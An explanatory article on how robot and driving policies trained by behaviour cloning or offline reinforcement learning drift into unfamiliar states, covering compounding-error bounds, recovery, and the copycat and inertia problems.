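# How policies trained on fixed datasets drift into unfamiliar states and get stuck

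## What does it mean for a policy to leave its data?

Engineers often teach a robot by collecting a fixed set of recordings, usually of a person steering it through a task. They then fit a neural network, called a policy, that maps what the robot observes to what it should do next. When the policy runs on its own, its actions determine what it will then observe, so a small mistake can put the robot in a situation that is not in the recordings. Some policies recover, but others keep making mistakes, stand still, or repeat one movement until time runs out.

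*LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated arm that tried to pick up a black bowl, missed, and then swung its empty gripper along the usual path towards the plate, as if it were holding the bowl. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025), a report on its authors' winning entry in a contest of simulated household chores, describes a robot that closes its gripper on empty air and gets stuck with it closed. The training data almost never showed a robot reopening its gripper after such a miss. When a human operator made a mistake in a step during data collection, the simulation went back to the start of that step, so the recordings contain almost only clean successes.

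### States, actions and rollouts

The state is where the arm, the gripper, the bowl and the plate are at one moment. The action is the command the robot executes next, such as a small movement of the hand together with "open" or "close". A policy usually receives only observations of the state, such as camera images and joint readings, and two different states can produce the same observation. One run of a policy from start to end is a rollout, and its number of steps is the horizon, H. Liu and colleagues allow 520 steps at 20 steps a second, so their simulated arms have 26 seconds to finish.

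Two common ways to train a policy on a fixed dataset are behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to predict the action the demonstrator took, given an observation. Offline reinforcement learning adds a reward, a number that scores each step. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as learning the policy with the highest total reward from a static dataset, with no new interaction during training. A cloned policy leaves its data by accident, but a policy trained with offline reinforcement learning does so partly by design, because it can only outperform the behaviour in the data by acting differently.

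### Why a good test score can mislead

Whoever or whatever produced the recordings also followed some policy, which Levine and colleagues call the behaviour policy. Run it many times, count how often each state occurs, and the result is its state distribution. The learned policy has a state distribution too, and the two need not match. The probability of a whole rollout shows why:

p(rollout) = d₀(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

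Here d₀ is the probability of each starting state, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and T is the probability that the environment then moves to a given next state. A different policy changes every π in the product, which changes the probability of every state after the first.

Engineers usually check a trained network by measuring its error on held-out data, which are recordings they set aside before training. Those recordings come from the behaviour policy's distribution. Suppose two policies choose the same action in every state that any demonstration contains, and differ only when the gripper has closed but the bowl is still on the table. One reopens the gripper and tries again, while the other heads for the plate. Both policies get the same score on any held-out set of clean demonstrations. Levine and colleagues point out that a bound on the error over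 the training distribution no longer holds once the policy is outside it. The error bounds in the next section address how fast the damage then grows.

Policies with similar error on recorded data can perform very differently when they act. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compared two simulated driving models with similar prediction error on recorded data. One drove successfully and the other crashed in every trial. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) compared more closely matched policies, a full robot policy and a variant without the readings of the arm's own position. The variant's error on recorded demonstrations was 0.93 to 1.03 times that of the full policy. In closed loop, where each action shapes the next observation, the variant succeeded in only 18.2% of rollouts on one set of object-moving tasks. The gap between the two kinds of evaluation also remains in driving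 research, where *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why leading driving models fail at simple turns, calls it well documented.

The largest mismatch between held-out error and success comes from a real robot. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to drop a ball into a basket with a low-cost arm, and compared their held-out error with their success across 930 rollouts. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. Its low error is partly an artefact, because Cowling scored this policy over 24 future steps and another over 100, and errors grow with distance into the future. But SmolVLA and π0.5 were both scored over 50 steps, and with 200 demonstrations their held-out errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, while their success rates were 38% and 73%.

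Almost all of that last difference came from rollouts in which the arm never left its rest pose. Among rollouts that did start, the two policies succeeded 71% and 73% of the time, and SmolVLA's held-out error tracked its success well. Held-out error is therefore informative about the states it covers, but it cannot detect an arm that never starts, because in every demonstration the operator eventually moved. This failure can happen even in a state that the data contain, since the untrimmed demonstrations begin with the arm idle in its rest pose. The stuck arm stays idle far longer than it did in the demonstrations.

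### Unfamiliar states and unfamiliar actions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes out-of-distribution (OOD) states from OOD actions, which are often conflated. An OOD state is one that the dataset does not contain, and it becomes a problem when the learned policy might reach it. An OOD action, as the paper uses the term, is one that the behaviour policy would not take in a state that the dataset does contain. For example, if every demonstrator kept lowering the gripper when it was five centimetres above a bowl, closing it there is an OOD action in a familiar state, and it probably leads to an OOD state. A robot can also reach an OOD state without taking an OOD action, as when the bowl slips out of an ordinary grasp. Once the robot is in an OOD state, asking whether its next action is OOD makes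 little sense, because there are no recorded actions to compare it with. Research on offline reinforcement learning has mostly focused on OOD actions, because a learner that overestimates their value will favour them. This is a training problem, separate from what happens after the robot has strayed.

A self-induced shift is a difference between training and execution states that the policy's own actions cause, such as the missed bowl. Other shifts have outside causes, such as new lighting, a worn joint, or a person bumping the arm. The lighting on Cowling's bench differed from training throughout, since the operator recorded the demonstrations at roughly 500 lux and the rollouts took place at 117 to 394 lux.

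An engineer can measure a change in lighting before choosing a policy, and it stays the same whichever policy runs, whereas a self-induced shift depends on the policy and changes with retraining. The two also interact, as when a dim image leads to a slightly wrong reach, which then moves the robot further from its training data. It may be impossible to tell from a video of the failure how much each shift contributed. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in simulation by resetting the scene to its normal starting state and replaying the recorded actions of a failed run up to a chosen step. Anything unusual about the resulting state must then come from the interaction, since the scene was not changed beforehand.

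### How far outside, and measured how?

Being outside the data is a matter of degree, because how well a policy does in a state seems to depend on how close the nearest recorded states are and how many of them there are. Checking for an exact match in the dataset is useless for a robot with cameras, since no two images match pixel for pixel and nearly every state of every rollout would count as new. Policies often do well in states that are new only in this sense. *VREgo* (2026), which trains a simulated arm on recordings of a person's hand, reports a policy that set a block on a tray in 94 of 100 layouts that no recording contained.

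Whether a state is close to the data depends on which measurements are compared. After a missed grasp, the camera image may look much like an ordinary one, because the cube is still on the table, only slightly displaced. The gripper's joint readings are clearly different, because the fingers have closed all the way, which they cannot do around a cube. *ACiT* (2026), which builds a policy around these readings, makes this argument and suggests that a policy that relies on the image will hold its pose or close the gripper again. Dimmer light has the opposite effect, changing every pixel but not the joint readings.

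A representation can also hide the difference between two states. In one household chore studied by Larchenko and colleagues, a robot that has just lifted a radio looks nearly identical to one that is about to put it back. The distance between these states is close to zero when measured from the current image alone, but large when the measure includes a memory of the last minute. Whether a state counts as unfamiliar therefore depends on the choice of measure, and a measure based on pixels can give a different result from one based on the task.

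### Being outside the data and being stuck

It is tempting to treat an unfamiliar state and a stuck robot as the same problem. They often coincide, but all four combinations occur.

While the *VREgo* arm carries its block to the tray, it is in states familiar from its data and is making progress. It can then stop making progress without leaving the data. In 49 of the 100 layouts, it set the block down and held it there until the episode ended, so it never turned to the next object. In the recordings, the hand also rests on the placed block for about a second before letting go. In one episode that *VREgo* examines closely, nearly every 50-step plan made with the gripper closed put the release at step 48. The arm carried out only the first 8 steps of each plan before planning again. The hand had not moved by then, so the next plan again put the release at step 48.

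Larchenko and colleagues saw a policy make progress in unfamiliar states. Their policy for all 50 chores sometimes picked up fallen objects, although the demonstrations contained no recoveries. Policies they trained on a single chore never did. They suspect that the variety of the other chores helped, in which case a fallen object was perhaps less unfamiliar to the 50-chore policy than it looks. The gripper closed on air is the remaining case, in which the state is unfamiliar and the policy makes no progress.

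A stall is a period in which an unfinished task makes no progress, whether or not the robot moves. A loop is a stall in which the same sequence of states and actions repeats, such as when a gripper closes beside a tipped-over pot, lifts, and closes beside it again. A loop can become a drift, as when Liu and colleagues observed repeated grasps of this sort moving further and further from the target.

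A policy is trapped when its own actions are unlikely to bring it back to useful behaviour before the episode ends. A stalled policy need not be trapped, because stalls can end by themselves (some of Cowling's arms started late). In a simulator, researchers can test directly whether a policy is trapped by saving the state and running the policy again from there. Liu and colleagues did this every 20 steps along one failed attempt to stack two bowls. The policy could still finish the task from the first two saved states, both before the failure, but the reruns from states after the failure did not succeed.

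Whether a policy gets trapped depends on both the policy and the state. *Let It Be Simple* restarted its full policy and the variant without arm readings from states that the variant had reached in failed rollouts. The variant recovered from 5.6% of them and the full policy from more than 90%, so the bowls and boxes were still reachable. Li and colleagues found the same pattern across four policies on a simulated two-armed robot. Each recovered from only 15% to 20% of the states drawn from its own failures, while other policies recovered from 58% to 70% of the same states. Some of that gap comes from selection, since every state was taken from a run that its own policy had already failed, but the states alone are unlikely to explain the failures.

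### An early case: ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau foresaw the difficulty in *ALVINN* (1989), which described a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University using a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a laser range finder. He trained it on 1,200 artificial road images, and it drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood. The artificial images showed the road from many positions and angles, so the data included views from off the centre line. Pomerleau wanted to replace them with images from a real drive, but warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need to learn how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

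*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) points out that a person who drives down the centre of the road never has to show how to recover from being off it, but a network trained on that person's driving will sometimes stray. The missing examples were therefore generated by computer. Software shifted each camera image seven steps to the left and seven to the right, a quarter of a metre at a time, and corrected the steering direction to match. With these 14 extra views per image, the network learned a road from about five minutes of watching a driver, and then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. The method relied on geometry to produce both the view from the wrong position and the correct steering response. Both are harder to produce for a robot that has knocked over a bowl.

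## How quickly do small errors carry a policy away from its data?

Suppose a policy picks a wrong action once in every thousand steps, at random. Over the 520 steps that Liu and colleagues allow their simulated arms, it will make at least one mistake in about 41% of rollouts. If it picks a wrong action once in every hundred steps, almost every rollout will contain a mistake. How much this matters depends on what happens after the first mistake. Researchers have proved that the total damage can grow linearly, quadratically, or exponentially with the horizon, depending on the assumptions.

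### The quadratic bound

The classical result compares a cloned policy with the expert, which is the theory's word for the demonstrator. Let every step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a rollout. Let ε be the policy's error rate, meaning how often its action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound, which they credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell:

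J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + H²ε

(They write T for the horizon, so the literature usually has T²ε.)

To see where the square comes from, imagine that the policy and the expert start in the same state and have the same luck, so that they stay together for as long as they choose the same actions. Until they first disagree, the policy is in a state that the expert visits too. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the policy's error rate on the expert's states at that step. After that, the training error gives no information about what the policy will do. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, and there are at most H of those. Adding up over all steps gives

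extra cost ≤ H × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H) = H × Hε = H²ε

One factor of H counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that a single mistake can spoil.

The bound is only an upper limit, and it is often uninformative. With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps it comes to 100, the largest total possible in 100 steps. Still, errors do grow quadratically in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. During training it receives the correct previous item, but at test time it receives its own last output. By the formula they quote, a 1% error rate in training can lead to about 29 wrong outputs in a sequence of 100.

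### Mistakes that can be undone

A driver who drifts slightly to the left can steer back within seconds, so one wrong action need not ruin the rest of a rollout. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound for such cases. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and measure ε on the states that the learned policy itself visits. Then

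J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uHε

The proof replaces the expert's actions with the policy's one at a time. The policy acts for the first k steps and the expert for the rest, so the expert takes every action when k = 0 and the policy does when k = H. Raising k by one switches one action from the expert to the policy. This can worsen performance only if the two disagree in the state the policy has reached, and then by at most u. Summing over all H changes bounds the total drop in performance by uHε.

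*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) calls the corresponding quantity for rewards the recoverability parameter, μ. It is the most expected total reward that one wrong action can lose, in any state and at any step, if the expert acts from then on. It is small if the expert can return to its usual states within a few steps. But if a robot can knock a glass off the table, one action may lose all the remaining reward. Then u is about as large as H, and the bound is quadratic again.

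The two bounds are less alike than they look, because ε is the error rate on the expert's states in one and on the policy's own states in the other. Cloning makes the first rate small, but the second may be far higher. Lowering the second usually takes training on the policy's own states, as in DAgger, where an expert labels the states that the policy visits. Also, u depends on how well the expert could recover from a bad state, and the policy may be much worse at recovering. The restart tests in *Let It Be Simple* showed how much two policies can differ in their ability to recover from the same states.

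A toy model, offered here only as an illustration, uses the policy's own chance of recovery instead of the expert's. At each step, a policy inside its data leaves with probability ε, and a policy outside returns with probability r. If p(t) is the probability of being outside at step t, then

p(t+1) = (1 − r) × p(t) + ε × (1 − p(t)), with p(0) = 0

For ε = 0.01, the expected number of steps outside is:

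| Chance of returning at each step, r | In 100 steps | In 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 114 |
| 0.01 | 29 | 76 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 17 |
| 1 (immediate return) | 1 | 2 |

When the policy never returns, doubling the length of the rollout triples the time it spends outside the data. With a smaller ε, that time would nearly quadruple, in line with the quadratic bound, but here the growth slows because most long rollouts have already left the data. With r = 0.1, doubling the length only doubles the time. The row for r = 0.01 reproduces Kääriäinen's example, whose formula is this model with r equal to ε.

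In this model, a modest ability to return greatly reduces the time outside. Halving the error rate to 0.005, with no chance of return, lowers it from 37 steps to about 22, whereas a one-in-ten chance of returning lowers it to 8.4. But the model is crude in at least two ways. It treats every step outside as equally bad, although the *VREgo* arm worked well in layouts that no recording contained. It also keeps the chance of returning, r, fixed, although Liu and colleagues saw repeated grasps move further and further from the target, which presumably makes a return less likely over time.

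### Three regimes

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses two properties to separate the problems in which cloning works from those in which errors compound. The first is whether the expert is in the policy class, which is the set of all policies that the chosen network could become under some setting of its weights. The second is whether the expert visits the states that the learner will reach.

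They express the second property as a density ratio, which is how often the learner visits a state divided by how often the expert does. C is the largest such ratio across all states. If a gripper is closed on empty air in one of every 10,000 recorded steps, but in one of every ten steps under the cloned policy, the ratio for that state is 1,000. If the recordings came from an expert who never misses, the ratio is infinite.

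In the easy regime, the policy class contains the expert, so enough data can drive ε to zero, leaving no errors to compound. In the hard regime, the class does not contain the expert, so some error remains however much data there is, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. Spencer and colleagues argue that quadratic growth is then unavoidable in the worst case without querying the expert again. They call the case in between the Goldilocks regime. The class still lacks the expert, but C is finite, so the policy's error rate on its own states is at most Cε. Substituting this into the linear bound gives an extra cost of at most uHCε, or H²ε if that is smaller.

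Even a finite C can be too large to give a useful bound. With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the upper bound on the policy's error rate is 10, but an error rate can never exceed 1. The guarantee of linear growth is useful only if the demonstrations contain a fair number of deviations, as Pomerleau's shifted road images did. Spencer and colleagues speculate that many real problems belong to this middle regime, and they propose using a simulator to reweight the demonstrations towards the states that the learner visits.

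Spencer and colleagues cloned experts on seven standard simulated control benchmarks, using 25 demonstrations for each. Nearly every clone scored within the expert's margin of error. On Walker2d, in which a two-legged figure has to walk, the clone scored 5,349 and the expert 5,496. The gap was larger on Ant, where the clone scored 3,353 and the expert 4,186, though the expert's scores also varied widely. Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks all fall in the easy regime and cannot reveal compounding error.

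### Cloning without quadratic growth

Foster and colleagues later showed that cloning can avoid quadratic growth in the easy regime, even with limited data. Their analysis uses the log loss, which penalises the policy by log(1/p) when it gives probability p to the expert's action. The logarithm turns the product that gives a rollout's probability into a sum. The environment's terms in that sum are the same for every policy, so minimising the total log loss selects the policy that makes the complete recorded rollouts most probable.

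With n demonstrations from a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in the same state at the same step, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

J(expert) − J(policy) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here J is expected total reward, R is the maximum total reward of a rollout, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The horizon H does not appear explicitly in the bound. If a task gives a reward of 1 for success and no other reward, R is 1 and the bound is the same for long and short tasks. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, R equals H and the bound grows linearly with H.

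This is consistent with the classical bound because an average error rate doesn't determine how errors are distributed across rollouts. With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, a policy makes one error per rollout on average. Every rollout might contain one error and leave the data, or one rollout in a hundred might contain 100 errors while the other 99 are perfect. The H²ε bound must hold even when the errors are spread evenly. Foster and colleagues instead bound the share of rollouts that contain any disagreement, and each of those rollouts loses at most R.

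That share is also the same whether one follows the expert and checks where the policy would have differed, or the reverse. The expert and the policy act identically until their first disagreement, so they are equally likely to disagree at some point in either case. Moving from the expert's states to the policy's states therefore does not raise the share.

The guarantee comes with conditions:

- The policy class must contain the expert.
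- The policy must share its parameters across time, as when one network handles every step. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| itself grows with H, and the bound becomes quadratic again if every step earns reward.
- The expert must be deterministic for the error to shrink in proportion to 1/n. With a randomising expert it can shrink as slowly as 1/√n. If every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy can then grow with H², even when the policy shares its parameters.

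Foster and colleagues show that counting mismatched actions instead of using log loss gives a similar guarantee if the class contains only deterministic policies and the chosen one fits every recorded action. When training stops short of the best fit, log loss gives a better guarantee because the leftover error is not multiplied by H.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. For each test, they trained a new network with the expert's architecture on the expert's rollouts. On Walker2d, the shortfall barely changed with the horizon. On Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, it shrank slightly, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples. It grew when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, and it grew a little in a simple car game. They attribute this growth to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the horizon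 grows, and a measure based on the networks' weights supports this explanation.

These tests confirm the theory where its conditions hold, but they provide little evidence about robots. Spencer and colleagues had judged Walker2d, one of the tasks, too easy to show compounding errors, and giving the learner the expert's architecture guarantees that the policy class contains the expert. Squared error also did about as well as log loss on Walker2d, so the flat curve there cannot be attributed to log loss.

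Robot policies often fail the condition on the policy class. In Larchenko and colleagues' radio chore, for instance, a policy that sees only the current image cannot imitate a person who remembers whether they are lifting the radio or putting it back. For such cases, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that minimising log loss can select a policy with about H times the error of the best policy in the class, where error is the squared distance between the policy's distribution of rollouts and the expert's. No other loss that adds up penalties step by step can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than H. A different kind of estimator can avoid this growth in principle, but it is impractical to compute.

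*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found a matching pattern in experiments where the learner saw less of the state than the expert did. The cloned policies' shortfall depended strongly on the horizon, while DAgger's depended on it less strongly. The paper compares this result with the flat curves of Foster and colleagues and suggests that a policy class that doesn't include the expert's policy may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a lack of data.

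### Exponential growth with continuous actions

So far an action has been either right or wrong. A robot's commands are usually continuous, so its policy is nearly always slightly wrong, and what matters is whether the small deviations fade or grow. Let x be the robot's distance from the expert's path, starting at zero, and suppose that each step adds a fresh error of 0.001:

x(t+1) = a × x(t) + 0.001

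With a = 0.9, a tenth of the old deviation disappears at each step, and x levels off at 0.01. With a = 1.1, x reaches about 138 after 100 steps. The policy's error per step is the same in both cases, so we could not tell them apart from held-out error.

The factor a depends on the environment, on how the policy acts off the path, and on the low-level controller that turns commands into motion. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses that controller and shows that ranking its settings by held-out error alone can give the wrong order. The paper's bound on failure is tightest for a compliant, heavily damped arm and loosest for a stiff, lightly damped one.

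A stable environment, in which disturbances die out by themselves, does not guarantee that *a* stays below 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this with a family of problems in which disturbances die out exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and a learner can match it closely on the expert's own states. Even so, for any learning method that returns a "simple" policy, execution error over H steps on at least one problem in the family grows like 1.05^H times the training error, up to a ceiling. At 100 steps that factor is about 130.

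A simple policy, in their sense, depends only on the current state, and its average action changes smoothly as the state changes. Any randomness it adds does not depend on the state. The theorem restricts the policy's form but not how it was trained, so it covers offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning.

The proof confronts the learner with two systems that it cannot tell apart. One version, with the paper's free parameter set to 0.2, has a state with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. The policy's command u₁ acts on x₁, whose next value is

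- in system A: 1.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + u₁
- in system B: −0.95x₁ + 0.3x₂ + u₁

The expert for A applies u₁ = −1.2x₁ − 0.3x₂, and the expert for B applies u₁ = 0.95x₁ − 0.3x₂. Both bring x₁ straight to zero. In this part of the state space, the demonstrations all have x₁ = 0, where both experts apply u₁ = −0.3x₂, so the demonstrations don't show how to respond when x₁ is not zero.

A learner that copies −0.3x₂ must still choose a response k × x₁. At each step, x₁ is multiplied by 1.2 + k in system A and by −0.95 + k in system B. Choosing k = −1.2 removes the deviation in one step in A, but more than doubles it at every step in B. The best compromise is k = −0.125, which makes the deviation grow by 7.5% a step in both systems, or more than a thousandfold in 100 steps. The first small deviation comes from another part of the state space, where the expert's action is a complicated function that a finite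 number of demonstrations cannot determine exactly.

System A would remain stable without any control, because a positive x₁ lowers x₂, which pulls x₁ back down through the term 0.3x₂. Copying the expert's −0.3x₂ cancels that term, so the learner destabilises the system by imitating the expert correctly wherever it has data. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their construction, the execution error of ordinary cloning rose during training even as its held-out error fell, and random actions did better than every learned policy.

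The theorem does not apply in several cases. A learner that knows the dynamics can restrict itself to policies that keep the actual system stable. Demonstrations that spread out around the expert's path, for instance because someone added noise while recording them, can show the learner how to correct a deviation. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that under such conditions the execution error of plain cloning grows at most linearly with the horizon.

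A policy that is not simple may also avoid compounding error. Suppose a system with one coordinate multiplies the deviation x by either +2 or −2, and the learner does not know which. A policy that applies −2x on odd steps and +2x on even steps will cancel the deviation within two steps, whatever the sign. Many robot policies also break the assumption that each action depends only on the current state, because they execute several actions from one observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) find in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that acting on older observations reduces compounding error. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, the error can grow like 2^H, up to a ceiling, for any policy learned from demonstrations alone.

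### Why both results hold

Foster and colleagues prove that error need not depend on the horizon, while Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it can grow exponentially with the horizon. The two results are compatible because they start from different measures of how well the policy fits the expert.

The guarantee of Foster and colleagues depends on the policy matching the expert's actions exactly. If the choice is between left, right and straight on, a policy can do this throughout almost every rollout. While it does, it stays in the expert's states, so there is no deviation for the environment to amplify. With continuous actions, even a command that is off by 0.001 counts as a disagreement. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can estimate a smooth function from n perfect samples to within about 1/n and still have an expected mismatch rate of 100%. Practically every rollout then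 contains a disagreement at the first step, and the bound of Foster and colleagues, though still true, allows the policy to lose all its reward.

The exponential result concerns the worst problem in a family. Foster and colleagues used a deterministic expert on Walker2d, which has continuous actions. The argument of Simchowitz and colleagues implies that the guarantee should not apply in that setting, but the shortfall still stayed flat. Exponential growth is therefore possible in a stable system but not typical.

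Rounding each command to one of a finite set of values makes exact agreement possible again. Some vision-language-action models, which map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions, do this. But the rounding error remains and can compound. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that with log loss the contribution of rounding grows no faster than H² if the system is stable and the policy gives similar action probabilities in neighbouring states. The choice of values also matters. Evenly sized bins preserve a suitable form of smoothness if the expert is deterministic and smooth enough. A learned set of values can have a tiny average rounding error on the expert's states and still lose a fixed share of the reward at every step, even in a stable system.

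How much errors compound in practice also depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) varied the number of demonstrations and measured how success changed with the number of actions a policy executes before it takes a new observation. When the expert's actions depended only on the current state, compounding error mattered significantly only with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations. With that dataset, the policy did best when it executed four actions at a time.

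## How can a policy's own past actions keep it stuck?

A wrong action can lead to more wrong actions by changing the world, as when a missed grasp leaves the gripper closed on air. It can also cause them more directly if the policy's inputs reveal its previous action. Some policies receive that action as an input. Others receive a car's speed or several successive camera frames, from which a network can infer the action.

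Drivers and robots rarely change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next. The previous action in a recording therefore predicts the next one almost perfectly, and a cloned policy can learn to simply repeat the previous action. Spencer and colleagues call this latching and give the example of a car that brakes by mistake. At the next step its inputs show that it is braking, so it brakes again, and this repeats at every later step. They also point out that robots often need to know their past actions, for instance to move smoothly, so removing this input has a drawback.

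### A policy that scores 98% and almost never restarts

A hypothetical car chooses between brake and throttle ten times a second, at a light that changes every five seconds on average. The demonstrator brakes on red and drives on green, so the action changes about once every 50 steps. A policy that always repeats the demonstrator's previous action is right on 98% of held-out steps. When the policy drives by itself, the previous action is its own, so once the car has stopped, it stays stopped. Even if the policy picks the other action once in 10,000 steps, its held-out accuracy is still 98%, and a stopped car has only a 3% chance of restarting in any 30 seconds.

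Suppose the policy also has a camera that misreads the light in 3% of frames, at random. A policy that follows only the camera restarts almost at once, but its 97% score on held-out data is lower than the copying policy's.

Combining the two inputs doesn't help. If the demonstrator was braking a moment ago, the odds that the next action is throttle are 1 to 49. A green reading multiplies those odds by 0.97/0.03, or about 32, which brings the probability of throttle to 40%. Braking is still the better guess, so the most accurate policy ignores the light and copies. With a camera that was right in 99% of frames, the probability would be 67%, and the most accurate policy would follow the light. (The stall also depends on always taking the likeliest action. A policy that picked throttle 40% of the time would soon get moving.)

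The calculation is correct for the demonstrations, where braking at the previous step is good evidence that the light was red a tenth of a second ago. But when the policy is driving and the car is stuck, braking at the previous step reflects only what the policy did.

### Cars and simulated robots that stay put

The best-known evidence from driving comes from *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019). Codevilla and colleagues trained policies in the driving simulator CARLA, using a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left" as inputs. They included the speed because a network needs it to decide when to accelerate or brake. But in the training recordings, a stationary car nearly always remains stationary, so the policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. As a result, the cars stopped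 too often and had trouble restarting, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

One study trained driving policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a program that knew the full state of the simulator. It attributed a failure to inertia if the car stood still, with no throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. On empty roads in a new town and new weather, 4% of runs timed out with 10 hours of data and 42% with 100 hours, while the success rate fell from 91% to 55%. Excessive caution at red lights does not explain this, because the cars trained on 100 hours ran red lights more often in those conditions than the cars trained on 10.

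The harm from extra data varied with the conditions, however. In the training town and weather, timeouts rose only from 1.3% to 2.3%, and in the new town under familiar weather they fell from 13% to 8%. One plausible explanation is that the network could extract little from the most unfamiliar images, so it relied mainly on the speed input. If so, unfamiliar conditions made the cars more likely to get stuck, although they learned the habit of staying still from the training data.

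The same habit appears in simulated robots that receive neither their speed nor their previous action. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) cloned experts on six control tasks, giving the clones only the joint positions at two successive moments. They call the copying of past actions the copycat problem. Some of their clones of Half-Cheetah, a running figure with two legs, never moved from rest. To look for copying, they trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On Walker2d, for instance, the mean squared error was 0.0046 for the clone and 0.0247 for the expert. Clones also tended to do worst on the tasks where their actions were most predictable relative to the expert's. But a robot that stalls for a reason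 unrelated to its action history is also easy to predict, so this test alone doesn't establish that copying is the cause.

In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test. They took recorded scenes in which the car was moving and the policy chose to keep going, then replaced all the earlier frames with copies of the current one so that the car appeared to be standing still. The road ahead was the same, but the policy now chose to stop in 41% of these scenes. When the policy was driving, many of its failures came from stopping for an obstacle and never restarting.

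### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) argue that a policy that copies its past actions has mistaken something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause, an error they call causal misidentification. Their example is a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. If the dashboard is masked, the network has to learn to brake from what is in the road, such as a pedestrian.

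De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the previous action to the inputs of policies for two control tasks and three Atari games. In Pong, they printed the previous action on the screen as a small number. The Pong policy that saw this number had a lower error on held-out demonstrations than the policy without it, but scored lower when it played. Across the tasks, policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it or never did. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game GTA V, in which a policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better but had about twice as many collisions.

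Their remedy is to find out by intervention which inputs matter. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train a single network on randomly chosen sets, blanking out the other inputs, so that it can act as a policy for any set. Then they either run some of these policies and compare the total rewards, or ask the expert what to do in states where the policies choose the most different actions. On the two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right inputs. But the method needs inputs that correspond to separate factors, which raw images do not provide, and asking the expert did not work on the Atari games. It also requires new interaction or new expert labels, so a fixed dataset is not enough.

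De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as a confounder, a variable that influences both the policy's inputs and the expert's next action. Spencer and colleagues reject this diagnosis, arguing that these variables are fully observed in the experiments, so nothing is confounded in the technical sense. With every relevant variable observed, unlimited data, and demonstrations that cover all states, plain cloning recovers the expert's policy. They conclude that the problem is covariate shift that the policy causes itself, through feedback. With limited data or an unsuitable network, the policy relies on the input that predicts best, and its own mistakes then corrupt that input. When they repeated experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, cloning gave reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks.

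The two accounts differ over how much more data will help. If Spencer and colleagues are right, more demonstrations should eventually cure the copying, provided they cover the states the policy will reach. De Haan and colleagues expect less from demonstrations alone, because the misleading correlation is present in all of them, and look to interventions to break it. The inertia results do not settle the dispute. Ten times as much data made the stalls worse, which seems to favour de Haan and colleagues, but all the data came from one town and one careful driver, who would seldom have been stationary on a clear road for no reason, so it lacked the coverage that Spencer and colleagues require.

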